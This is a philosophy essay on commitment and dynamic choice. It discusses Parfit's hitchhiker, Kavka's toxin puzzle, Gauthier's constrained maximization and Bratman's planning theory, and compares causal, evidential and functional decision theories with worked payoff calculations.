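Few of these remedies help someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of him. He has no later rounds in which a reputation could benefit him, and it is too late for a rule or a delegate to affect the prediction.

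The economist Michael Woodford's "timeless perspective" of 1999 comes closer to his situation. Suppose a bank is planning inflation for this year and all future years, and can bind itself from next year on. People have already formed their expectations for this year, so the best plan is inflation of 2 this year and 0 every year after. If the bank made a new plan next year, it would again want 2 for that year only, and it might never reach 0. Under the timeless perspective, the bank gives the first year no special treatment. It follows the pattern it would have chosen if it had committed itself long ago, which here means 0 from the start.

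Halperin thinks Woodford is right, and mentions the absurdities of what economists call the period-0 problem. But he treats the timeless perspective as an argument about how to pose a problem of optimal policy, not as an alternative decision theory. This view is reasonable if the bank can bind itself, because the perspective then only helps it choose which binding plan to adopt. The view is harder to defend for a bank with full discretion. Suppose the public expects 0 this year and the governor leaves inflation at 0. She gives up a gain of 2 because a plan made long ago would have required it, though perhaps nobody ever made that plan. The resolute chooser had at least adopted the plan it carried out. The governor is acting like someone who takes one box without having promised anything, and Halperin advised that person to take both.

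## Parfit's hitchhiker

Unlike Woodford's governor, the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker has made a promise, and he got out of the desert because someone believed it. According to both CDT and EDT, he should break that promise.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises her a great reward once she has driven him home, because he can't pay her now. He cannot lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, handing over the reward would be worse for him than keeping it, so he knows that he would keep it. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

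Although deciding to keep his promise would get the man home, Parfit argues that he cannot simply decide to do so, because "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If the man can decide to pay, he must believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests. Parfit also assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, which rules out a man who promises sincerely and changes his mind at his front door.

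Parfit was examining the self-interest theory, under which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and acts irrationally if he does what he believes will be worse for himself. He calls someone who always follows this theory "never self-denying". A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may do badly through incompetence, because he misjudges the risks. The man in the desert does badly because of what he is like, even though he misjudges nothing. Parfit's other example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. If she cared less, she would avoid this, but her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

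Parfit doesn't think such cases refute the theory. The theory gives each person a single aim, that his life go as well as possible for him, and this aim doesn't include never being self-denying. If the man could have made himself trustworthy before his journey, the theory implies that he should have done so. Parfit compares this to a doctor advising a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the advice isn't to blame.

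So on the self-interest theory, it is rational to become someone who pays, even though paying is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He presents it as a consequence of the theory, not as his own view of what people should do about their promises. He allows that there may be other reasons to keep a costly promise, and later in the book he argues that we should reject the self-interest theory.

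### The robber and the coconut

Parfit defends this verdict with a case based on Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a house far from town and hears the owner call the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe within five minutes. Opening the safe is dangerous because the robber would still have a reason to kill the whole family, who could describe his car to the police. Refusing is dangerous too. The owner drinks a drug that causes a short spell of madness. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

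The owner was rational to take the drug, and he would be irrational to cure himself while the robber is still in the house. But the things he does while drugged are irrational. Parfit concludes that a motive can be rational to acquire and irrational to lose, even though the acts it leads to are irrational.

David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. He objected that the mad acts are useful because they convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does. Nothing the owner does afterwards makes any difference to the robber, but the owner still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It is hard to believe that this is rational merely because it comes from a useful state of mind.

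However, the drug takes away the owner's self-control, whereas a traveller who pays is clear-headed. Another of Parfit's cases is closer to the hitchhiker. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to make the other his slave. The slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, which frees him because there is no longer any point in threatening him. Then the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. In 1984 Parfit argued that refusing would be irrational, even though it was rational for the slave to become someone who would refuse. In 2001 he added that the former slave's disposition has already saved his life once and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and argued that it would still be absurd to die for the coconut.

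The traveller at his front door is in a similar position, because his trustworthiness got him home and now does nothing but cost him money. But he stands to lose much less, and he has made a promise to someone who helped him. Parfit grants that the idea of staying true to a disposition one has gained from "has some appeal" when it concerns promises. The coconut case shows that a disposition's past usefulness is not always enough to make acting on it rational, but it leaves open whether a traveller who has promised has a reason to pay.

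Parfit also rejects an argument that some people give for the rationality of keeping costly promises, which appeals to what the self-interest theory implies we should believe. Suppose that people could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep such promises. Under that theory, they should then acquire this belief, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. Parfit answers that this does not support the belief, because if the theory is true, the belief is incompatible with it and therefore false, and if the theory is false, its implications about what to believe give the belief no support.

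### A driver who reads faces

Yudkowsky turned the story into a test of decision theories. In his version, the traveller is about to die of thirst. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is extremely good at reading small facial movements, and both men are perfectly selfish and perfectly good at game theory. Ekman will drive the traveller to town if it is in his own interest, so he asks whether the traveller will pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. The traveller says yes, but Ekman tells him he is lying and drives off.

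*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, raises the fare to $1,000 and adds that the driver doesn't want to bother taking anyone to small claims court. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same fare and values the risk of death at −$1,000,000. These retellings raise the stakes well above an uncomfortable night and give the driver a clear motive, so readers can work out what she will do.

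Preston Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) lists the case's other conditions. The traveller must care only about getting home and keeping his money, so promises and gratitude mean nothing to him. He must have no way to bind himself to paying. The driver must be unable to force him to pay or to make refusing as bad for him as paying.

Suppose survival is worth 1,000,000 to the traveller, the fare is 1,000, and the trip costs the driver 200 in time and fuel. The game has three stages.

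```
In the desert: the traveller promises to pay 1,000
  |
The driver chooses
  |-- drives off ................ traveller 0, driver 0
  |-- takes him to town
        |
      The traveller chooses
        |-- pays ................ traveller 999,000, driver 800
        |-- keeps the money ..... traveller 1,000,000, driver -200
```

Backward induction starts in town, where the traveller gets 1,000,000 by keeping the money and 999,000 by paying, so he keeps it. The driver foresees this. Taking him would cost her 200 and driving off costs her nothing, so she drives off. His promise doesn't change the payoffs, so it doesn't affect either choice. Both end with 0, although both would have preferred the outcome in which he pays.

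In this solution, a driver who knows that the traveller is selfish and reasons well can work out what he will do without looking at his face, just as Barro and Gordon's public works out what the bank will do. Her skill at reading faces matters when she has to tell travellers who would pay from those who would not.

### Detecting a lie and predicting an act

Parfit's driver notices that the traveller doesn't believe his own promise. Greene points out that the driver cares whether he will pay, and that his present belief is useful to her only as evidence of that, since he might change his mind in town. The difference matters for the three kinds of chooser from the weekend tree. The table shows what each gets from a driver who can only detect lies, and from one who correctly predicts what the traveller will do.

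| Traveller | Expects in the desert | Does in town | Driver detects lies | Driver predicts conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | to pay | keeps the money | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind himself | to keep the money | would keep the money | 0 | 0 |
| Resolute | to pay | pays | 999,000 | 999,000 |

A naive traveller does best when the driver can only detect lies. He sincerely intends to pay, so the driver takes him to town, where he finds that he would rather not. Parfit ruled out this case by assuming that nobody believes the traveller will pay unless it is true. In Arbital's version, the driver asks the traveller whether he has really thought through what he will do, which is likely to turn a naive traveller into a sophisticated one. Greene concludes that the traveller's openness must mean that other people can reliably predict his conduct. The calculations below assume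 that the driver predicts what the traveller will do.

### What CDT and EDT do in town

A CDT agent in town compares what each act would cause. Neither act can put him back in the desert, so paying is worth 999,000 and keeping the money is worth 1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* observes that he already knows in the desert that he will reason this way.

An EDT agent also keeps the money, although he took one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so was evidence that the box was full. Drivers rescue people who will pay, but he can already see that he is in town, so the probability that the driver rescued him is 1 whether or not he pays. His values are therefore also 999,000 for paying and 1,000,000 for not paying. Like the CDT agent, he can foresee this in the desert, and the driver leaves him there.

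His refusal depends on knowing where he is. Imagine a feverish traveller who can't tell whether he is in a hospital bed or still lying on the sand. A voice asks him to agree to pay the driver. Agreeing will cost him 1,000 if he is in hospital and nothing if he is hallucinating. The driver decided whether to rescue him by predicting his answer. Suppose she rescues 90 per cent of people who would agree and 10 per cent of people who would not. To an EDT agent, agreeing is worth 0.9 × 999,000 = 899,100 and refusing is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, so he agrees. If the fever then clears and he finds himself in hospital before he has paid, he will want to withdraw his agreement. A CDT agent refuses throughout. Greene objects to EDT because the agent's choice switches in a similar way between versions of Newcomb's problem in which he knows what the box holds and versions in which he doesn't.

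Other theories do recommend paying. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent who follows their theory does better in this problem than CDT and EDT agents, without making any binding commitment.

### How good must the driver be?

Let V be the value of survival, c the fare, h the chance that the driver rescues someone who would pay, and f the chance that she rescues someone who would not. A payer who survives also loses the fare, so his prospects in the desert are worth h(V − c). A non-payer's are worth fV. It is better to be a payer when

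h(V − c) > fV

or, dividing both sides, when h/f is greater than V/(V − c). With V at 1,000,000 and c at 1,000, that ratio is about 1.001. If the driver rescues half of the non-payers, she needs to rescue only slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the payers.

Suppose the driver takes exactly those travellers she expects to pay, and is right about either kind with probability a. Then h = a and f = 1 − a, and it is better to be a payer when

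a > V/(2V − c)

which is 50.025 per cent. The corresponding figure in Newcomb's problem was 50.05 per cent. The margin above chance is smaller here because the traveller saves the fare only if he survives, whereas a two-boxer collects the thousand dollars whether or not the other box is full.

In Parfit's own story the driver needs to be much more accurate. If avoiding a night in the desert is worth 1,500 to the traveller and the reward is 1,000, the formula gives a required accuracy of 75 per cent. A traveller with less at stake gains less from being a payer, so he would need a driver who hardly ever mistakes a non-payer for a payer. Parfit's traveller always gives himself away, so his driver easily meets that requirement.

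These thresholds take h and f as given, but both depend on the driver's own calculation. If p is her probability that a traveller will pay, she gains by taking him only if

1,000p > 200

so she should take anyone who seems more than 20 per cent likely to pay. Suppose that half of all stranded travellers are payers and that she reads nine faces in ten correctly. A traveller who looks honest then has a 90 per cent chance of paying, and one who looks dishonest has a 10 per cent chance. She takes everyone who looks honest and nobody who looks dishonest, so h is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the same chances that Greene uses.

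If the driver reads only six faces in ten correctly, a traveller who looks dishonest still has a 40 per cent chance of paying, so the driver takes everybody and non-payers end up better off by exactly the fare. If only one traveller in ten is a payer, the same driver takes nobody, because even a traveller who looks honest has only a 14 per cent chance of paying. Travellers gain nothing by being payers in either case, because a weak reader of faces rewards payers only if what she sees sometimes changes her decision.

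That is more likely when the traveller doesn't know what the trip will cost her. Suppose it could cost anything between nothing and the full fare, with every amount equally likely, and that half of all travellers are payers. Her chance of taking a traveller is then equal to p. If she reads 52 per cent of faces correctly,

h = 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008

f = 2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.4992

and a payer's prospects are worth about 500,300, against 499,200 for a non-payer. At 51 per cent the non-payer is very slightly ahead, and the two are level at about 51.1 per cent. Arbital suggests that a driver who is "fairly good at reading faces" would be enough to make the problem important. On these assumptions, she can be a good deal worse than that.

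### What changes on the road to town

The traveller's preferences are the same in town as they were in the desert, but the driver can no longer leave him behind, so he has nothing to gain by being a person who pays.

Unlike the cyclist's storm, his arrival in town was foreseen. The best plan in the desert was "If I reach town, pay", which covers the situation he is now in. He is therefore dynamically inconsistent, and the economists' diagnosis fits him well.

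Strotz's consumer is inconsistent because his earlier and later selves disagree about how much each year's pleasure is worth, whereas the traveller's selves agree about the value of every outcome. Suppose we ask each man, before he starts, what he wants his later self to do, taking as fixed everything that will have happened by then. The consumer of 1956 wants his 1957 self to divide the 210 units equally. The traveller wants to keep the money if the driver has already brought him to town. His only reason for wanting to be someone who pays is that the driver will act on her prediction of what he will do.

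For the same reason, a change of plan harms the traveller only if someone foresees it. If the driver mistakenly trusts him and he then keeps the money, he gets the outcome his earlier self liked best. The consumer of 1956, by contrast, is worse off by his own standards when his 1957 self overspends, whether or not anyone predicted it. The traveller is much closer to Kydland and Prescott's government, which wants nobody to build on the flood plain but will protect any houses built there. His payment corresponds to the second-period measure g₂, and the driver's decision corresponds to what people did in the first period in anticipation of g₂.

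One person can also be both driver and hitchhiker. Greene describes getting himself to go running by promising himself that he will run three laps of the park instead of his usual four. This works only if he believes the promise. If he predicts that after three laps he will think it best to run the fourth, he expects to run all four and stays at home. He then misses three laps of exercise because he would not have stopped at three.

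### Contracts, deposits and consciences

Anything that makes keeping the money worse than paying removes the problem, provided the driver can tell that it is in force. An enforceable contract is the obvious remedy. Suppose a court would make a defaulting traveller pay the 1,000 fare plus 500 in costs. He will pay voluntarily if the chance of ending up with that bill is above two thirds, since he would then expect to lose more than 1,000 by defaulting. But the driver would have to sue after the trip, when her fuel is already gone. If suing would cost her more than she could expect to recover, she won't do it. The traveller knows this, so her threat to sue is no more credible than his promise to pay.

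A deposit can secure the payment without a court. Suppose the traveller has his father's watch, which is worth 1,500 to him and 300 to a dealer. He gives it to the driver in the desert, and she will return it when he pays. In town he pays the 1,000 because he values the watch at 1,500. The driver could leave him in the desert and sell the watch, but she would make only 300, while completing the trip earns her 800. If the dealer would pay 900, she would do better to leave him and sell it.

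A conscience works in the same way. If keeping the money would cause guilt as bad as losing 1,500, keeping it is worth 998,500 to him, less than the 999,000 he gets by paying. A CDT agent with such a conscience pays in town, so a driver who can see that he has one will take him. He is still never self-denying, because breaking his word would be worse for him. Parfit's trustworthy man, by contrast, pays even when keeping the money would leave him better off overall.

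General benevolence is less reliable, because paying only moves 1,000 from one person to another. A traveller who cares equally about everyone has no reason to pay unless the driver would make better use of the money. Greene points out that a utilitarian with a better cause would also keep the money, and that a driver who could predict this would leave him behind.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, recommends this kind of remedy for similar cases. Someone so proud that he would rather be ruined than give in will refuse a blackmailer's demand even if he follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others.

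Greene is right that a traveller who can bind himself faces a different decision problem from the one Parfit meant, but real people can usually bind themselves in some way, which may be why the case seems so artificial. Greene finds the same structure in David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return, so he gives none, and both lose their harvests. Hume's farmers have no kindness for each other and no trust. With either, or in a village where people remember who helped whom, they could bring in both crops.

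### Did the traveller ever have a choice?

One may object that the traveller never gets to choose whether he is rescued. The driver decides that in the desert, where the traveller can only talk, and by the time they reach town the traveller can only decide whether to pay the fare. Schwarz makes this objection about someone who already faces a blackmailer and could avoid ruin by paying one dollar. He argues that this person should pay, because not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". By the same reasoning, a traveller who is safely in town shouldn't pay for a rescue he already has. Even Greene, who wants to replace the standard theories, says that agents who follow them "suffer massive losses before they have any choices to make".

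The objection is right that a CDT agent doesn't choose 1,000 over his life, since nobody offers him that choice. But his prospects in the desert are much worse than a payer's. If the driver rescues 90 per cent of payers and 10 per cent of non-payers, a payer's prospects are worth 899,100 and a non-payer's are worth 100,000. Once they are in town, the non-payer is 1,000 better off. Schwarz accepts that both comparisons make sense. He describes the comparison in the desert as a question for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life, and he warns that the answer depends on the environment. If drivers rescued only people who would refuse to pay, the engineer would build an agent that refuses.

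People are sometimes in the engineer's position towards themselves or their children. Parfit and Schwarz can both advise them to develop a conscience or a habit of keeping promises before they travel, without claiming that a selfish traveller who lacks both should pay. This advice is too late for a traveller who has already broken down. In the few minutes while the driver is looking at him, he can help himself only if a person can sincerely decide to do something he expects to have no reason to do.

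## The toxin puzzle and the case for keeping to a plan

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay the man a million dollars if, at midnight that night, he intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. If he has it, the money will be in his account by ten the next morning, hours before he is due to drink. He may then change his mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

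The man would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars, so the offer looks easy to accept. His first idea is to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change his mind in the morning. But someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink it, and at most, Kavka writes, he intends to intend. The man then thinks he had better drink the toxin, but he notices that by the afternoon the money will already be in his account or not, so drinking would only make him ill.

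Kavka rules out the obvious workarounds. The contract forbids the man to arrange for a hitman to kill him, or for his assets to go to his least favourite political party, if he doesn't drink. He may not use a hypnotist or arrange to forget the facts. Remembering Newcomb's problem, he looks for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, but he is the first person to receive the offer. Even with a perfect record of earlier winners drinking, an EDT agent who had already checked his bank balance would not drink, just as the EDT traveller in town did not pay despite the record of drivers.

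The intention at midnight corresponds to the traveller's sincerity in the desert, and drinking the toxin corresponds to paying the fare. But the driver wanted the fare, whereas nobody wants the man to drink. The man has also made no promise and owes the billionaire no gratitude, so any reason he has to drink can only come from his earlier intention or the plan it was part of. The puzzle therefore avoids a complication in the hitchhiker case, where some people think the traveller should pay simply because he gave his word.

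The scanner detects what the man intends tonight but doesn't predict what he will do tomorrow, so the billionaire is like a driver who can only detect lies. Suppose the man would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. A naive chooser, who sincerely intends to drink the toxin and then changes his mind, gets $1,000,000. A resolute chooser drinks it and gets the equivalent of $990,000. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he won't drink it and gets nothing. The naive chooser does best, but a man who has understood the offer can't decide to be naive.

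Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so people can no more intend whatever they like than believe whatever they like. If intentions were inner performances or orders to oneself, the man could perform one at midnight. Kavka also concludes that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. The million-dollar prize gives the man a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but he has no reason to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form this intention just by making a decision. Some philosophers disagree, including those who think it is rational to drink the toxin, which would let a rational person intend to drink it without any tricks.

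### Conditional cooperators

David Gauthier came to this view through the problem of cooperation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared straightforward maximizers with constrained maximizers. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, even when he could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with others, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

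The first of these claims depends on how well people can tell how others are disposed to act. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell. We can work out what the claim requires using the earlier prisoners' dilemma, where the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

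Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, let p be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, let q be the chance that he takes the other for a cooperator while the other sees what he is, so that he cooperates and the other exploits him. In all remaining encounters both defect. The average payoffs are then

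constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq

Everyone starts from the 1 that mutual defection pays. Constrained maximizers gain 2 when they cooperate with each other and lose 1 when somebody exploits them. Straightforward maximizers gain 4 whenever they exploit someone. It is better to be a constrained maximizer when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. Then p/q is 4, above the required 2.5, and constrained maximizers average 1.7 against 1.4 for the others. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the required ratio rises to 6.5, and with p and q unchanged they average 0.98 against 1.08. At these values of p and q, the two kinds do equally well when constrained maximizers make up a fifth of the population. Even if almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, p must be more than twice q.

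So while the hitchhiker only has to meet a driver who can read him, constrained maximizers must be readable, be able to read other people, and have enough partners of their own kind.

None of this shows that keeping an agreement is rational once the other party has done his share. Gauthier defended that view by claiming that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. Parfit attacked this claim with the case of the bomber and the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that the former slave should refuse the coconut and die, but he later changed his account.

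### Better off than without the plan

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) returns to Hume's two farmers. The farmer whose corn ripens first is about to sell his land and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation. He considers only what will be best for him from now on, so his neighbour can't expect help in return and doesn't help him, and they both harvest alone. Gauthier thinks the farmer is mistaken about his reasons, because the farmer wants his life to go as well as possible and his way of deliberating prevents it.

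The farmer would do better still if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it. Gauthier grants that the farmer could do both, but argues that he can't choose them together, because anyone who chooses to give a sincere assurance already intends to keep it. The best course of action the farmer can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and then help. He can't be sincere today if he knows that he will weigh his reasons for helping differently at harvest time, which answers the objection that those reasons are stronger today than they will be then.

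People need not carry out every sincere plan. Gauthier imagines promising to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If little depends on the meeting, he should break the promise. But he can't make an exception for every plan that was a mistake. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. The offer was needlessly high, but if the buyer felt free to go back on any offer he later thought too generous, an owner who knew this would not sell to him.

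His solution is for the agent to compare how well his life can now go if he keeps his commitment with how well it would have gone if he had never made any such commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, he should keep it. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is best from now on. The buyer who offered $100 should therefore pay, provided he would rather have the object at that price than not have it.

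Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. He imagines two farms on a lane that leads to the public road. The farmer at the far end proposes to stop sharing the upkeep of the stretch they both use, because his neighbour will have to maintain it anyway. The neighbour threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. Suppose a usable lane is worth 10 to each of them and the upkeep costs 6. If they share the cost, each gets 7. If the neighbour pays for everything, he gets 4, and if nobody maintains the lane, he gets 0. The table applies the test to the hitchhiker, the toxin and this threat after it has failed.

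| Commitment | Result of keeping to it | Result if he had never made it | What the test recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | 999,000 | 0 | Pay |
| Drink the toxin | 990,000 | 0 | Drink |
| Abandon the lane | 0 | 4 | Maintain the lane |

The neighbour knows in advance that he would not carry out his threat, so he cannot make it sincerely. A promise to return help differs from a threat because it falls due only after it has worked, whereas a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. By the time the traveller reaches town, his plan has got him what he wanted, but the neighbour would have to act knowing that his plan had failed.

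Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it was also rational to carry it out. He gave up that defence in 1994, because someone who carries out a failed threat ignores what its failure has shown him.

The new test has a drawback, which Gauthier shows with another harvest example. The first farmer gets 5 if the two do not cooperate. If they do, he has a 0.8 probability of getting 8 and a 0.2 probability of getting nothing, so an assurance to help whatever happens is worth 6.4 to him on average. But under the test he would not have to keep that assurance if he were unlucky, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. His neighbour would get 10 if both helped, 9 if he kept to himself, and nothing if he helped and got no help in return. The conditional promise is therefore worth only 8 on average to the neighbour, so he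 declines and the first farmer gets 5.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose money by retaliating today, yet still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In the same way, a farmer who often gives risky assurances could honour one that turned out badly. But no policy can include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if it had never had the policy. On stricter theories, agents follow whichever policy was best in advance, so the unlucky farmer would have to keep his word even if this were the only harvest he ever shared.

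### What the sophisticated chooser loses

Edward McClennen's case for resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), starts from the losses of people who foresee that they will abandon their plans. The present-biased agent with two weekend rewards is an example. Its sophisticated version paid the friend and ended up with 13 on Sunday, while its resolute version ended up with 15. On Monday, Saturday and Sunday, the agent values the 15 more than the 13, so it would always rather have been resolute.

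Gauthier makes the same point about the toxin. Suppose the contract allowed the man to bind himself. He could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in his mouth, and a time lock would release the toxin in the morning. The night would be horrible, but most people would put up with it for a million dollars. If so, Gauthier argues, it must be rational simply to decide to drink, which brings the same money and the same illness without the horrible night.

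A sophisticated chooser will answer that he never had this cheaper option, since he could foresee that he would not drink. His answer assumes that a choice late in a decision tree should be the same as it would be if the tree had started there. McClennen calls this assumption separability and rejects it. People who accept separability correctly predict that they will abandon their plans, but they cannot defend it by pointing out that they act on it. Gauthier adds that a rational person chooses among the acts he can perform according to his reasons. Being rational does not limit what he can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill would.

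This is a good reply to the claim that resolute choice is impossible, but it is less effective against someone who accepts that he could drink the toxin and asks why he should. McClennen's comparison shows that resolute people do better than sophisticated people who foresee the same problem, but not that the resolute outcome is best at every date. On Saturday the weekend agent would most like to take the 10 immediately, and on the afternoon after the scan the man would most like to have the million and no illness.

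### Regret at the end

Michael Bratman agrees that plans can make it rational to resist a present preference, but he doesn't think this applies to the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill in the details as they go, which lets them organise their lives and coordinate with others. Someone who reconsidered everything at every moment would lose these benefits. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains that Bratman nevertheless rejects both resolute and sophisticated choice. He thinks resolute choosers are too slow to respond to a new ranking of their options, and that sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes keep to a plan they currently rank lower.

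Bratman proposes that planners should consider how they will see things when the plan is complete. If they would then regret having given it up, they have a reason to resist the temptation to change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman allows exceptions because regret can be misguided.

The weekend agent passes this test. On Sunday it will be glad it waited for the 15, and it would have regretted taking the 10. The man with Quinn's pain device also has a good reason to stop at a setting he chose in advance, because if he keeps changing his plan he will end up in agony and regret it. The man with the toxin has no reason to expect regret if he pours it away, since drinking it would make him ill for the evening and earn him no extra money. Similarly, the traveller who has reached town has no reason to expect regret if he keeps his money.

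Bratman's view therefore supports plans that protect an agent from a passing change in his preferences, but not plans whose whole benefit comes from someone else's response to them. An agent who accepts this view can work out before midnight that he will have no good reason to drink the toxin, so he won't form the intention or receive the money.

Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin. He would ask what the man who drank it has to regret, since the man is $990,000 better off than if he had never made the plan. Bratman can reply that the money was no longer at stake in the afternoon, so the man could have had it without the illness. Gauthier is comparing what happened with a life in which the man never made the plan, while Bratman is comparing it with one in which he made the plan and then dropped it. Bratman has the advantage that the man can still drop the plan when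 the vial is in front of him. Gauthier concedes that his own alternative is usually no longer available by then.

In more recent work, Bratman suggests that someone who should keep to a plan despite his present preferences may also be under rational pressure to change those preferences. This makes resisting temptation easier to explain, since the person need not act against everything he wants. The suggestion would help the drinker only if he had some reason to start wanting a day of illness.

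### When must a disposition be useful?

Parfit objects to any argument that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. In his 2001 paper, he asks when a disposition must be useful if the acts it produces are to count as rational.

Gauthier's early answer was that the agent must have had good reason to expect a benefit from the disposition when he acquired it. On that answer, the man on the island must die rather than hand over the coconut, even though ignoring threats has turned out badly for him. Gauthier then required that the disposition should actually have made the agent's life go better. But if the former slave would have died earlier without it, he must still refuse to hand over the coconut. The 1994 test has the same result in that version of the story, because he has done better with the commitment than without it, when he would already be dead.

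Gauthier could require that the disposition be useful at the time of the act. That would save the man on the island, who would now be better off if he stopped ignoring threats. But trustworthiness is useful to the traveller only while the driver is deciding whether to take him. Once in town, the traveller would do better to lose it just long enough to keep his money. A disposition to drink the toxin is likewise useless after midnight. The requirement would therefore make it irrational to keep many of the promises Gauthier wanted to defend.

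Gauthier's defence rests on a contrast between action and belief. A belief can be useful and false, because its truth doesn't depend on whether it benefits the believer. Gauthier thinks actions have no similar standard that is independent of benefit. The agent's aim is that his life should go well, so we should judge his way of deliberating by everything it does for that aim, including the assurances it enables him to give. Deliberating as the self-interest theory requires defeats that aim, and Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a theory if another one avoids this.

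Parfit replies that a theory of rationality can be useful without being true. Suppose a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. This belief would be worth having, but it would still be false. Gauthier accepts that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. Since the self-interest theory also tells people to acquire useful dispositions, Parfit and Gauthier disagree only about whether the acts that result from those dispositions are rational.

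In most of Parfit's cases this disagreement has little practical effect, because someone who accepts the self-interest theory can take a drug or visit a hypnotist. Kavka's contract forbids such methods. A clear-headed person can collect the million by making up his mind to drink if Gauthier is right, but has no legitimate way to get it if Parfit is right. Some people might succeed by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that many of us would half believe that taking the money and not drinking would bring bad luck, which might be enough to produce the intention.

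Parfit's objection also applies to the drinking. The plan succeeds because the man has the intention at midnight, and drinking the toxin in the afternoon contributes nothing. Parfit would therefore call the drinking an unwelcome side-effect of a useful state of mind. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also denies that the drinking inherits its rationality from the intention. He rejects both Gauthier's argument and a simpler one, that the man has made himself a promise. Kavka had already allowed that a person who took pride in never releasing himself from such promises might win the money. That person would have a reason to drink that most people lack, much as the traveller's conscience can make it worthwhile for him to pay.

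### Judging the plan or the afternoon

Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, begins with a doubt about whether commitment is ever worth having, since it seems redundant if someone prefers the option he is committed to and irrational if he does not. Andreou argues that a rational agent can nonetheless be resolute. If so, people need outside commitment devices only when they are less resolute than they should be. She also explains that such devices are a poor substitute for resoluteness, because a suitable one may be hard to find and a habitual procrastinator can put off arranging it.

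Some defenders of resoluteness argue that a person can rationally carry out an intention because he can rationally decline to reconsider it. Hinchman (2015), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks how this could make it rational to act on an intention that the person would abandon if he did reconsider. He suggests that someone who forms an intention expects his later self to be "swept along" by the story of what he is doing. This is plausible for a runner halfway round a familiar route. It seems less plausible for Kavka's man, who has the whole morning to think, receives the money before he is due to drink the toxin, and so has a strong reason to ask whether he still needs to drink it.

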